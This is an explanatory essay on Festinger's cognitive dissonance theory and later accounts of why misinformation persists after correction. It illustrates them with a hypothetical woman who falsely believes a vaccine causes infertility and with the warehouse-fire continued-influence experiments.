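# Cognitive dissonance as a way to predict which misinformation beliefs persist

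## Festinger's theory of conflicting beliefs

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort a person feels when two things they know or believe, and care about, conflict. The American psychologist Leon Festinger built a theory around it in a 1957 book, and by the end of the 1960s it was among the most researched ideas in social psychology. Festinger thought that people usually try to get rid of the discomfort, often by changing what they believe, and the change need not bring them closer to the truth. For example, a smoker who learns that smoking is harmful might quit or might decide that the research is shoddy.

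Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. People who believe it often go on believing it after they see good evidence against it. One possible reason, according to Festinger's theory, is that giving up the belief may be more uncomfortable than finding fault with the evidence. Some researchers have also used the theory to predict which false beliefs will last. Whether it can support such predictions depends largely on what Festinger specified, and he was precise about some parts of the theory but loose about others.

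Suppose Dana falsely believes that a common vaccine causes infertility, and has refused the shot. Her friends share the belief, and she once read an article that supported it. Then her doctor tells her there is no link, and she hears about a large study that also found none.

### What counts as a conflict

Festinger's basic unit is the *cognition*, which is any single thing a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. He included opinions and values as well as facts, arguing that people hold an opinion only if they think it is correct. Dana's cognitions therefore include both "I refused the shot" and "the vaccine causes infertility", although only the first is true.

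Two cognitions are *consonant* if one follows from the other, and *dissonant* if the opposite of one follows from the other. In the open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe dissonance more simply, as one bit of knowledge that "suggests the opposite" of another. Festinger's example of dissonance was a person who feels afraid despite knowing that only friends are nearby. Cognitions with no bearing on each other are *irrelevant*, such as how long a letter takes to cross the Atlantic by boat and how a dry July affects Iowa's corn. Irrelevant cognitions can become relevant. Dana may know that the vaccine's maker also sells a heart drug, but the fact means nothing to her until she reads that the company hid the drug's side effects.

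Festinger allowed that one cognition may "follow from" another by logic, by custom or by what a person has learned from experience, so a pair of cognitions can be dissonant for one person but not for someone raised elsewhere. He also meant the pair to be judged on its own. Dana may suspect that the vaccine's maker paid for the study, but her belief and the study's result are still dissonant, because by themselves they point in opposite directions. Her suspicion is a separate cognition that she can use to ease the conflict.

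People often face such conflicts when they get new information or when others disagree with them, especially people they like and on subjects they care about. Decisions almost always create conflict too, because the rejected option usually had some appeal. Festinger's first main claim was that dissonance motivates people to reduce it, much as hunger motivates them to eat, and that this motivation grows with the dissonance. His second was that people avoid situations and information likely to increase it.

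Reality still limits people's freedom to believe whatever is pleasant. *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, which recasts Festinger's ideas in terms of how the mind predicts its surroundings, highlights his view that cognitions form "by and large" a "mirror, or map" of reality, and that reality presses on them to keep the map accurate. This pressure is strongest when people can check for themselves. Someone who passes a building every day cannot convince themselves that it is somewhere else. Dana cannot check directly whether a vaccine affects fertility, so she has to rely on what other people tell her, which leaves her much more room to believe what she prefers.

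Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, criticize Festinger for using "dissonance" to mean the theory, the clash between cognitions, and the feeling that the clash produces. It is clearer to use the word only for the feeling, because people can hold contradictory beliefs without being troubled by them. Finding a contradiction in someone's beliefs therefore does not show that the person feels uncomfortable.

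### How much dissonance

Festinger made the amount of dissonance depend on how important the cognitions are to the person and on what share of them conflict. To work it out, pick one cognition, such as Dana's belief, and list everything else she knows that is relevant to it. Give each item a weight for its importance. Call the total weight of the dissonant items D and the total weight of the consonant items C. Then:

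magnitude of dissonance = D / (D + C)

Irrelevant cognitions drop out. The figure runs from 0, where nothing conflicts with the belief, to 1, where everything does.

Later summaries describe the magnitude of dissonance loosely. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) describes it as the proportion of dissonant to consonant cognitions, and *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* (Tueanrat and Alamanos, 2026) describes it similarly. Read literally, this is D / C, but Festinger wrote of a weighted proportion of all the relevant relations, which puts both kinds in the denominator. The two ratios produce the same rankings, because whenever one rises the other does too, but their values differ and D / C has no upper limit.

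The weights in Dana's case are invented to show the arithmetic. Her refusal of the shot weighs 5, her friends' agreement 3 and the article 2, which makes 10 in support of her belief. The large study weighs 4 and her doctor's word 2, which makes 6 against it. If she keeps the belief, her dissonance is 6/16, or 0.375. If she drops it and changes nothing else, her refusal, her friends' agreement and the article conflict with her new position, so her dissonance is 10/16, or 0.625.

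So the false belief is more comfortable to hold. Half of the weight in its favour comes from Dana's own refusal, which is not evidence about the vaccine. The refusal counts because it would be awkward to have refused a harmless vaccine for a bad reason.

The two figures always add up to 1, so the comparison depends only on which side is heavier. Festinger proposed a similar threshold for decisions. He thought reversing a choice would become a practical way to feel better only if more than half of the relevant cognitions conflicted with it. This makes it hard to change Dana's mind with a single piece of evidence. With her doctor's word still at 2, the study would have to weigh more than 8, over twice its present weight, before dropping the belief became easier than keeping it.

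The ratio does not measure how much is at stake in a conflict, so the stakes have to be considered separately. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, yet Festinger also held that a conflict over something important is worse than one over something trivial. Dana could have the same ratio of 0.375 whether her beliefs conflict over which brand of tea is best or over whether she can have children.

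### Ways of reducing it

Festinger described three main ways to reduce dissonance: change one of the conflicting cognitions, add consonant ones, or make the conflict less important.

Changing a cognition is the most thorough way to reduce dissonance. If the cognition is about the person's own behaviour, the simplest method is often to change the behaviour, as when a smoker quits. Dana could give up her belief, with or without getting the shot. Adding consonant cognitions reduces the dissonance without removing the conflict. Festinger expected his smoker to read criticism of the cancer research avidly and avoid anything that praised it. Similarly, Dana might join an online group of people who share her fears. A person can also treat the conflicting cognitions as less important. Dana could tell herself that one study doesn't matter much.

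*Explaining away* means keeping a belief by reinterpreting or discounting the evidence against it. It is not a separate method in Festinger's list because it usually combines two of them. Dana adds the cognition that the vaccine's maker paid for the study, which lowers the study's weight. If that weight falls from 4 to 1, the evidence against her belief weighs 3 out of a total of 13, and her dissonance drops from 0.375 to 0.23, even if her suspicion carries no weight of its own. She might reduce her dissonance further by deciding that the study covered a different vaccine, which would make it irrelevant and remove it from the calculation. Festinger expected people who cannot avoid unwelcome information to respond in a similar way, by misreading it or denying that it is valid before they have fully taken it in.

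| What Dana does | Dissonant weight | Total weight | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief, changes nothing | 6 | 16 | 0.375 |
| Drops the belief, changes nothing else | 10 | 16 | 0.625 |
| Keeps it and finds new supporters (weight 4) | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Keeps it and discounts the study from 4 to 1 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Drops it and gets the shot | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

As the last row shows, dropping the belief looks so bad only while Dana keeps refusing the shot. If she changes her mind and gets the shot, the 5 points attached to her behaviour move to the other side, and she ends up more comfortable than when she began. Discounting the study works slightly better on these numbers, and it doesn't require her to change her behaviour.

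If the arithmetic were the only constraint, she could give no weight to the study, then none to her doctor, and reduce her dissonance to zero. People generally do not manage this. Festinger explained that some cognitions are harder to change than others.

### Resistance to change

Dissonance can last because some cognitions are hard to change. Festinger called this *resistance to change* and traced it to two main sources. The first is reality, since a person walking down the street can hardly believe that they are sitting at home. The second is consonance with other cognitions, because changing a cognition that fits with many others creates new conflicts. Dana's belief may be tied to a distrust of drug companies, a preference for natural remedies and a dozen conversations with her friends. Her opinion of the study, which she heard about last week, is tied to very little, so it should be easier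 to change.

Behaviour can also be hard to change. The change may be painful or involve loss, the present behaviour may be satisfying in other ways, or the change may be impossible. Dana can still get the shot, but a parent who withheld a vaccine from a child who then caught the disease cannot undo that decision. On Festinger's account, that parent has a much stronger reason to keep believing that the vaccine was dangerous.

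When a supposed fact rests mainly on other people's agreement, it resists change more if supporters for the alternative are hard to find. Festinger thought that a belief could survive even clear disproof if it was difficult to give up and fellow believers were close at hand, and he applied the idea to groups whose prophecies had failed. Dana's friends therefore strengthen her belief by agreeing with it, and they also leave her with little company if she changes her mind.

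Festinger concluded that the dissonance between two cognitions can never exceed the resistance of the less resistant one, because at that point that cognition changes and the conflict ends. If Dana's trust in the study is easier to give up than her belief, she will stop trusting the study before her discomfort can exceed that trust's resistance to change. He also inferred that someone close to this limit might look for *more* contrary information, to increase the dissonance until one cognition changes. He therefore expected people with moderate dissonance to avoid unwelcome news, but did not expect this of everyone.

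Festinger did not think people could always relieve dissonance. They may look for support and not find it, or meet new disagreement while looking. They then stay uncomfortable, and if the dissonance is large enough, an observer should be able to see their discomfort.

### Later versions of the theory

Later psychologists kept much of Festinger's theory but disagreed about what causes dissonance. Elliot Aronson proposed an early revision, now known as the self-consistency version, in which dissonance arises when something violates an important part of a person's self-concept. *Taking a Closer Look* (Thibodeau and Aronson, 1992) defends this version. On this view, the study bothers Dana because she thinks of herself as sensible, and sensible people do not turn down a safe vaccine over a bad article. However, experimenters have reported dissonance reduction in capuchin monkeys, which presumably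 have no elaborate self-image to protect. This is evidence against the idea that dissonance requires a threatened self-image.

According to the action-based version, cognitions guide action, so a conflict between them is unpleasant mainly when it makes acting difficult. Reducing the conflict helps people carry out what they have chosen to do. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2020), in *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function*, describe the process as "a motivated protection of a strongly held cognition". Dana might live with the contradiction for months and feel it sharply in the week of a vaccination appointment.

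Because of these differences, each version of the theory could give a different figure for Dana's dissonance, even if her beliefs stay the same. A self-consistency theorist would give heavy weight to whatever makes her look foolish in her own eyes, and an action theorist to whatever bears on the appointment.

### What a prediction needs

If Dana keeps her belief and dismisses the study, an observer can say that her trust in the study was less resistant to change than her belief. If she changes her mind, the observer can say the opposite. Both explanations fit the theory, but neither is a prediction, because the observer learned which cognition was less resistant only by seeing which one changed.

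Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues note that Festinger never specified when a person would prefer one way of reducing dissonance to another, beyond remarking that it depends on the situation, the personality and the particular cognition. The list of ways has also grown. Tueanrat and Alamanos cite a classification with seven categories, which include forgetting the matter and denying responsibility for it, and they quote Festinger's own later remark that there are "lots and lots of avenues of dissonance reduction". Vaidis and Bran point out that a person who does not change an attitude may still have felt dissonance and reduced it some other way. Most laboratory tests of the theory have nonetheless measured only one way of reducing dissonance, usually attitude change.

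Small changes in the weights can reverse the forecast. Suppose Dana's doctor also delivered her sister's baby and has looked after the family for years, so the doctor's word has a weight of 7 instead of 2. The evidence against her belief now totals 11, and the support is still 10. Keeping the belief would produce dissonance of 11/21, or 0.52, and dropping it would produce 10/21, or 0.48, so the forecast is now that she drops it. The theory doesn't determine whether the right weight is 2 or 7, so someone has to find out from Dana.

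Festinger conceded that it was impossible to list all of a person's cognitions. He asked researchers to name the specific cognitions involved, explain why they considered them dissonant and specify which changes would reduce the conflict. He also suspected that people differ in how much dissonance they can tolerate, and he suggested that psychologists devise a test of this tolerance.

Before Dana hears about the study, an investigator would have to ask how much she would mind having refused the shot for nothing, what her friends would think if she changed her mind, how much she trusts her doctor, and how readily she believes that companies buy scientific results. The investigator would use her answers to predict in writing which of her cognitions would change and how, before showing her the evidence.

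## The psychological cost account of misinformation

To predict whether Dana will keep her belief, an investigator needs some idea of what makes a false belief easier or harder to keep. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (Efstratiou and De Cristofaro, 2022) lists many such conditions. It reviews work from psychology and computer science on why people accept false claims online, and uses cognitive dissonance to connect that work. Its central idea is that when beliefs conflict, people keep the one with the least *psychological cost*, meaning the one that is least uncomfortable to hold.

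The psychological cost account is meant to explain *adherence to misinformation*, which is how likely a person is to believe, share or otherwise endorse a false claim, and to what degree. It concerns sincere recipients like Dana, not trolls or professional propagandists. On this account, an intervention succeeds if it makes misinformation less comfortable to hold, and anything that makes it more comfortable helps it survive.

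### Why a false belief can be comfortable

Some attempts to fight misinformation are based on the assumption that people who see a wider range of information will revise their views to match it. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro object that this treats people as if they took in all information and considered it equally. Dana's belief ties her to her friends and justifies her refusal, so a study that would quickly convince a stranger may not change her mind.

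The account also fits the distribution of misinformation. The review cites estimates that false news makes up only about 0.15% of an average person's media diet, and that the vast majority of Americans never share links to it. If false claims were irresistible, they would be much more common. They probably last where conditions make them comfortable to believe, so it is useful to identify those conditions.

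Dana need not be foolish to behave this way. In Bayesian reasoning, the usual model of rational belief, evidence determines how far people should change their beliefs, and changing them has no cost. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the cost of changing a belief depends on the distance between the old belief and the new one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. By this measure, going from 90% sure to 10% sure that the vaccine causes infertility is more than ten times as far as going from 90% to 70%. Fear of ostracism, or of admitting a mistake, can add to people's resistance to changing their minds. Someone who faces these costs may have good reason to change their beliefs less than the evidence alone would justify.

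However, this is the cost of *changing* a belief, and Efstratiou and De Cristofaro write about the cost of *keeping* one. An intervention could affect either. Dana's doctor could make her belief less comfortable by showing her one study after another, but she might still keep it because telling her friends she had changed her mind would be worse. The doctor could instead make changing it easier, for instance by mentioning that other patients read the same article and later got the shot. If people keep the less costly of two beliefs, both approaches should work, but the review classifies conditions only by how they affect the cost of keeping the false one.

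### Belonging and accuracy

Much of the cost in this account is social, and here the review draws on a model of political belief. Van Bavel and Pereira (2018), in *The partisan brain*, wanted to explain why members of political parties accept false claims that suit their side. They suggest that people assign each possible belief a value according to the benefits they expect from it, compare the values, and choose. With some of the goals left out, their formula is:

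value of the accurate belief = w₁ × accuracy − (w₂ × belonging + w₃ × certainty + w₄ × status + …)

Each w is the weight a person gives to a goal, and it varies with the person and the situation. Suppose that, after weighting, accuracy is worth 6 to Dana, belonging 5 and certainty 3. The accurate belief has a value of 6 − (5 + 3), or −2, so she keeps her friends' view. If she finds company elsewhere and belonging falls to 2, the value becomes 6 − (2 + 3), or +1. She can now accept the study, although she has learned nothing new about the vaccine.

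The social goals are subtracted only where the group is wrong. When a party's position happens to be true, loyalty leads its members to a true belief. In some groups, such as scientists and jurors, being accurate is part of being a member, and Van Bavel and Pereira say that the social goals should then be added. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro ask whether other groups could also come to value accuracy.

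In this model, dissonance is a conflict between goals. A party supporter may want to be accurate but also want the party's leader to look popular. The supporter can ease the conflict by caring less about accuracy or by lowering the standard for what counts as accurate. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro argue that a shared belief can also become the basis of a group, as it has for some opponents and supporters of vaccines.

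Two later projects tested whether identity has an effect of its own. Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, compared three explanations of why people accept political news: it supports their values, it fits their prior beliefs, or it makes their own side look good and the other side look bad. As their title indicates, they favour the last. *Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three experiments, with 1,459 participants in total, on newly acquired identities. People have not had years to build up beliefs around a new identity, so if it still shapes what they believe, prior beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an effect of identity is not by itself evidence of dissonance, because people could favour their group's claims out of habit or because doing so is pleasant, without first feeling any conflict.

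### What raises and lowers the cost

The table below gives the full classification. In the starting situation, Dana has heard from her doctor and knows about the study, and her friends still agree with her. Each example changes one thing about that situation.

| Condition | Cost of keeping the false belief | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | Falls | A nurse posts that women like Dana and her friends are stupid and selfish |
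| Correction that leaves gaps | Falls | Her doctor says the claim is false but does not explain the cases in the article |
| Unawareness that misinformation lingers in memory | Falls | She accepts the correction and assumes that the claim can no longer influence her |
| Echo chamber | Falls | She starts getting all her health news from her friends' group chat |
| Hostile exchange | Falls | She trades insults with strangers under a post about vaccines |
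| Exaggerated idea of the other side's contempt | Falls | She thinks most doctors despise her, so a rumour that they hide infertility cases seems fair |
| Attention to accuracy | Rises | Someone asks her to judge whether an unrelated headline is true before she opens the chat |
| Sense of free choice | Rises | Her doctor tells her that the decision is hers and invites questions |
| Complete correction | Rises | Her doctor explains what the article got wrong and what did cause the cases |
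| Learning that one's view is rare | Rises | She finds out that one person in twenty agrees with her, having guessed half |
| Seeing that the issue is complex | Rises | A friend asks her how the vaccine would prevent a pregnancy, step by step, and she cannot say |
| Deliberative conversation | Rises | She and a vaccinated colleague compare what they have read, both wanting to know the answer |

In theory, people respond to *identity threat*, which is information that makes their group or their place in it look bad, by defending their side. The review cites experiments by Rothschild, Keefer and Hauri, in which people who read about a scandal in their own party became more outraged at the *other* party, especially if they were strong supporters. It also cites Nauroth and colleagues, who found that gamers were more inclined to denounce scientific findings after seeing research that linked video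 games to aggression. A false claim that protects the group then becomes more comfortable to hold, presumably because giving it up would feel like siding with the attacker.

Attention to accuracy is supposed to have the opposite effect. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro think that people generally want to be right but are distracted on social media by other goals and too much to read. They prefer indirect reminders. Pennycook and colleagues, for example, asked Twitter users to rate the accuracy of a nonpolitical headline. A direct challenge may provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist when people feel that someone is limiting their freedom. A sense of free choice is on the list for the same reason, since Dana has less to defend if nobody is pushing her. The link between attention and discomfort is less clear. Someone who stops to check a claim may notice that it is false and feel no worse.

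Memory is the hardest entry to understand as a cost. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang told people that the victims of a bus accident were elderly and then withdrew the claim, but it still influenced how people understood the accident. The influence was weaker if the researchers had warned people about this tendency beforehand. The review concludes that holding misinformation has a lower psychological cost for people who do not know that it lingers. Yet someone who does not notice that an old claim still affects her has no conflict to resolve, so the cost is low only in the sense that she is unaware of the problem.

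A false claim often explains something, and an incomplete correction, which only withdraws the claim, leaves people without an explanation. Many people dislike that uncertainty, and going back to the claim relieves it. A complete correction supplies the true explanation and also answers the obvious excuses people might use to accept the correction but go on as before. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro suggest that one striking explanation may work better than several unconnected ones. For example, some of the most prominent people spreading anti-vaccine claims during the COVID-19 pandemic had interests in alternative medicine. If the person who wrote Dana's article sells fertility supplements, her doctor could tell her so, and her suspicion of people who profit from health advice would then count against the article as well as the study.

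Uncertainty can also weaken a belief. After Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain how certain policies worked, the participants rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. The review therefore lists seeing an issue's complexity among the things that raise the psychological cost of misinformation, though it acknowledges that ambiguity can also do harm. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the person is uncertain about. A bare denial leaves Dana with only the false explanation for the cases in the article, whereas a request to explain how the vaccine causes infertility exposes a gap in that explanation.

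People who hold unusual views often overestimate how many others share them. When Leviston, Walker and Morwinski surveyed about 5,000 Australians, 7.2% believed climate change was fake, and they thought half the country agreed with them. Repetition makes the overestimate worse. Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that readers give five articles that all rely on one source about as much credit as five articles with separate sources. A view seems socially safe to people who think half the country shares it, and it stops seeming safe when they learn the real figure.

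In an echo chamber, a group whose members hear only from people who agree with them, a false claim goes unchallenged, so believing it causes little discomfort. Contact with the other side does not necessarily help, because people in a hostile exchange concentrate on protecting their group rather than on being accurate. For Dana, then, arguing with strangers might be no better than spending another evening in the group chat. The review contrasts hostile exchanges with deliberative settings, where participants respect each other and share a goal. Zhang found that people in such settings were willing to change opinions for which they had little evidence, even extreme ones.

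The entry on contempt concerns misinformation about the other group. Moore-Berg and colleagues found that American partisans overestimate the other party's prejudice against them by about double. People who expect contempt can think of their own hostility as self-defence and accept an ugly rumour without guilt. They lose that excuse when they see the other side more realistically. This has little direct bearing on the belief that a vaccine causes infertility, but it could affect which stories Dana believes about the doctors who recommend it.

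None of this measures psychological cost. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro wrote a literature review, in which they call dissonance a "conceptual binder" for the research they discuss. They say they are assuming that people feel varying degrees of dissonance when they encounter misinformation. Each entry therefore combines a finding, such as the gamers' reaction to the research on aggression, with an interpretation in terms of comfort, and the findings could all be correct even if the interpretation were wrong.

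The classification also gives only the direction of each effect. If Dana's doctor delivers a complete correction in a contemptuous tone, the explanation should raise the psychological cost of her belief and the contempt should lower it. Without knowing the size of each effect, we can't predict whether she will keep the belief.

### The ten recommendations

Efstratiou and De Cristofaro turn their classification into ten recommendations for people who design social media platforms or campaigns against misinformation.

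| Recommendation | Condition it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid attacking people's identity | Identity threat |
| 2. Avoid overloading people with information, so that they can deliberate | Attention to accuracy |
| 3. Remind people about accuracy before giving them new information | Attention to accuracy |
| 4. Tell people that misinformation lingers in memory | Unawareness of lingering misinformation |
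| 5. Tell people how many others really hold a fringe view | Learning that one's view is rare |
| 6. Correct every part of a false claim and leave no gaps | Incomplete and complete corrections |
| 7. Label true information as well as false | None directly; closest to incomplete corrections |
| 8. Probe people's understanding indirectly | Seeing that the issue is complex |
| 9. Keep conversations between groups deliberative | Hostile exchanges and deliberative conversation |
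| 10. Correct mistaken ideas of how other groups see one's own | Exaggerated idea of contempt |

The seventh fits the account least well. It is meant to stop people from inferring that a post must be true because nobody has labelled it false. That inference is reasonable when the set of labels is incomplete, and it does not depend on discomfort. The second is similar, since a tired reader can misjudge claims she has no wish to believe.

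Echo chambers appear in the classification but have no recommendation of their own. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro think breaking them up is worthwhile but worry that hostility will replace isolation, so their ninth recommendation is about how groups talk once they are in contact. They even question whether people should offer accurate information before anyone has tried to make the setting deliberative. A sense of free choice also has no separate recommendation, but it influences all the recommendations because the researchers advise working indirectly wherever possible.

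The order of the steps also matters. Before telling Dana she was wrong, a clinic that followed this advice might ask her what she had heard and how she thought the vaccine affected fertility. It might then explain the article's mistake, and only after that mention how few people share her view. The review predicts that combinations like this will work better than single measures, although how well each one works is a separate question.

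### How the account differs from Festinger's theory

Efstratiou and De Cristofaro define dissonance as the *process* of resolving conflicting beliefs by explaining some of them away. This definition makes resolution part of dissonance, so it leaves little room for someone who stays uncomfortable for months, or who eases the conflict by changing her behaviour or deciding that the subject isn't important. For Festinger, explaining away was only one of several ways to relieve dissonance.

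Some of their conditions translate into Festinger's ratio. The table below applies invented changes to Dana's weights from the previous section.

| What changes | Dissonance if she keeps the belief | Dissonance if she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| An insult to her friends raises the weight of their agreement from 3 to 8 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| She learns that her view is rare, and the weight of their agreement falls from 3 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
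| A complete correction reduces the article's weight from 2 to 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Thinking about accuracy raises the study's weight from 4 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She thinks about accuracy and also learns that her view is rare | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With these weights, no single change makes dropping the belief more comfortable than keeping it, but two together do. This is one possible reason combined interventions might succeed where each would fail alone. An intervention could also have a real effect that an investigator would miss by asking only whether Dana had changed her mind.

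Festinger also treated a cognition's importance as separate from its resistance to change, so the ratio alone did not determine the outcome. Suppose Dana has campaigned against the vaccine under her own name. Even at a ratio of 0.56, she might find it easier to stop trusting the study than to retract her public statements, or she might find neither possible and remain unhappy. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro combine importance and resistance into a single cost. If Dana keeps her belief, they would say that keeping it had a lower cost than the alternative. This is simpler, but it does not distinguish a person who is comfortable with a false belief from one who is miserable with it and cannot see a way out, and the two probably need different kinds of help.

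The account uses a single psychological cost for both believing and sharing misinformation, but a person can do one without the other. Dana might forward an article she half doubts because it will please her friends. A reminder about accuracy could make her hesitate to forward it but not change what she believes. An investigator would have to decide in advance whether to predict belief or sharing.

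### Zhou and Shen's account

*Persistence of Misinformation*, by the communication researchers Yanmengqian Zhou and Lijiang Shen (2025), also uses dissonance to explain why misinformation lasts, but gives it a smaller role. It starts from the observation that a correction always contradicts what a misinformed person already thinks, then combines three theories of how people respond to messages they disagree with.

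The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues developed social judgment theory in the 1960s. On any issue, a person finds some positions acceptable, rejects others, and has no firm view about the rest. A message changes minds most when it is as far as possible from the person's present view without entering the range they reject. That range widens as the issue becomes more important to them. People also see a position they reject as further from their own than it is.

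The account also includes dissonance theory, largely as Festinger formulated it. The remaining theory concerns three motives: people may want to reach the correct answer (*accuracy motivation*), protect their self-image (*defence motivation*), or make a good impression on others (*impression motivation*). Zhou and Shen argue that defence motivation is usually the strongest when someone corrects a belief about politics or health, because such beliefs have become part of how people see themselves.

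In an earlier article, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024), Zhou and Shen added errors that need no motive. People see links between unrelated events, and they look for evidence that fits their expectations even when they have nothing to gain. Dana may know two women who had trouble conceiving after the shot. She could conclude that the vaccine was responsible without wanting it to be true or feeling any conflict. In Efstratiou and De Cristofaro's account, her belief would survive because it was comfortable, but Zhou and Shen's account allows that it might survive because she had made an ordinary mistake.

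Zhou and Shen support their account with two online experiments of their own. In one, 658 people who favoured vaccines and 338 who were hesitant watched either a video refuting the supposed link between vaccines and autism or one promoting it. In the other, 208 people who accepted climate change and 200 who denied it watched three scientific messages or three misleading ones. Both groups in the climate study preferred the messages that agreed with them. The gap between ratings of the two kinds of message was wider among deniers than among believers, and the bias was stronger among people more certain of their views.

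The vaccine results are harder to interpret. Hesitant participants rated the two videos about equally on how factual and effective they were. Zhou and Shen read this as a sign of defence motivation, reasoning that these participants had not examined the unwelcome video closely. But defensive viewers might also have been expected to prefer the video on their own side, and people who were simply unsure would have rated both similarly. The bias was also no stronger among hesitant people who connected the issue with their values, although defence should have been most visible in that group. The outcomes Zhou and Shen describe are ratings, attitudes and intentions, not discomfort, so the experiments show biased judgment without showing that dissonance caused it.

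The two accounts also imply different advice for Dana's doctor. The 2022 review recommends a complete correction. Social judgment theory implies that a complete correction could be too much at once if "the vaccine has no effect on fertility" falls within the range of claims Dana rejects. A more modest claim, for example that infertility after the shot is much rarer than she thinks, might shift her belief further. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro have no comparable reason to prefer a smaller step.

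They also disagree about how much corrections achieve. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro are fairly confident that corrections raise the psychological cost of misinformation, at least when they do not come from an opponent in a hostile setting. Zhou and Shen think that correcting people afterward has little value. They recommend *inoculation*, which means warning people about a misleading argument and rebutting a weak version of it before they encounter the argument itself. Both pairs cite Chan and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 20 experiments. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro emphasize its finding that detailed corrections were the most effective, while Zhou and Shen emphasize its finding that detailed corrections were associated with more persistent misinformation.

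Zhou and Shen (2024) suggest that people sometimes accept a correction because outside pressures or rewards make the change easier to justify, and that this kind of acceptance is shallow and short-lived. For example, a patient might agree with her doctor about a vaccine because a new job requires it, then return to her old view once the job is secure.

In practice, they disagree most sharply about repetition. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro think corrections probably need to be consistent, with little contrary information in between. Zhou and Shen fear that frequent, intense correction keeps bringing the false belief to mind and gives people practice in defending it. If Dana's doctor raised the subject at every visit, the review suggests her belief would gradually become less comfortable, whereas Zhou and Shen would expect her to become more certain of it.

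## Memory, inattention and ordinary inference as rival explanations

Dana could keep her belief without feeling discomfort. She might not recall her doctor's correction when she needs it, she might pass the claim on without considering whether it is true, or she might have sensible reasons to doubt the study. Researchers have a separate explanation of misinformation for each possibility. If one of them is right about Dana, her doctor's efforts to make the belief less comfortable could change very little.

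### The warehouse fire

The *continued influence effect* occurs when people keep using misinformation in their reasoning after it has been corrected. Psychologists usually study it with a made-up news story in which a later report withdraws an earlier claim. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. They adapted the story from an earlier experiment, and other researchers have used it many times since.

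In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests that the fire began with a short circuit in a closet. The fifth says that the closet had reportedly held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which the paint and gas would explain. Some students read in the eleventh message that the closet had been empty. Afterwards the students answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

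Students who had read the correction still gave an average of 3.40 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas explanation. Those who never saw a correction gave 3.88, which was not significantly more. Of the corrected students, 80% recalled the correction, so most had not simply missed it. Few students seem to have held a firm belief about the cause, since only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Many corrected students apparently knew that the claim was false but still used it when a question needed an explanation.

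Another group read that the closet had been empty all along, and that the manager of a shop across the street, which sold paint and gas cylinders, had raised the alarm. Most of these students remembered what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 answers of the same kind. The effect therefore required a claim that explained the fire, not just a mention of paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, also found that bringing the materials to mind in an unrelated task did not produce the effect.

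If the claim lasts because it explains something, a replacement explanation should weaken it. A second experiment tested this with 81 students. Some learned that the closet was empty and also that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind.

| What students read | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
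|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| The rags only, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction had almost no effect. Adding the rags as a replacement explanation closed about three quarters of the gap between students who had read the false claim without a correction and students who had never read it. But students who knew about the rags still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as the other students who had read that claim, so the replacement did not erase it.

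Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested whether the students kept relying on the false claim because they had drawn conclusions from it before the correction arrived and could not find them all afterwards. They placed the correction either directly after the claim or several messages later. Students who read the correction directly after the claim relied on the claim just as much as those who read it later, although they had had little time to draw conclusions.

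These results weaken the case that misinformation survives mainly through discomfort. Festinger expected strong dissonance only over things that matter to a person, and no student had a reason to care what was in an imaginary closet. If a false claim can outlast its correction even there, Dana's loyalty to her friends and her embarrassment about refusing the shot may be doing less to sustain her belief than they appear to. But results from students with nothing at stake cannot show how much those motives add for someone like Dana.

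The benefit of offering an alternative cause is less well established than the continued influence effect itself. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the fire study online with 78 people. A plain correction reduced references to the paint and gas, which it had not done in the Michigan study. Adding the arson evidence made no clear further difference, but the two groups had only 21 and 25 members, too few to settle the question. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, cite several other experiments in which an alternative did help, though often without eliminating the effect.

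### Two versions of the memory account

Psychologists disagree about where memory goes wrong. In the *model-updating* account, people who read about an event build a mental model of what happened and why, and the false claim explains part of the event. If a retraction offers no other explanation, removing the claim would leave a gap in the model, so people update it only partly and keep reasoning from it. In Dana's model, the vaccine explains why the women in the article could not conceive.

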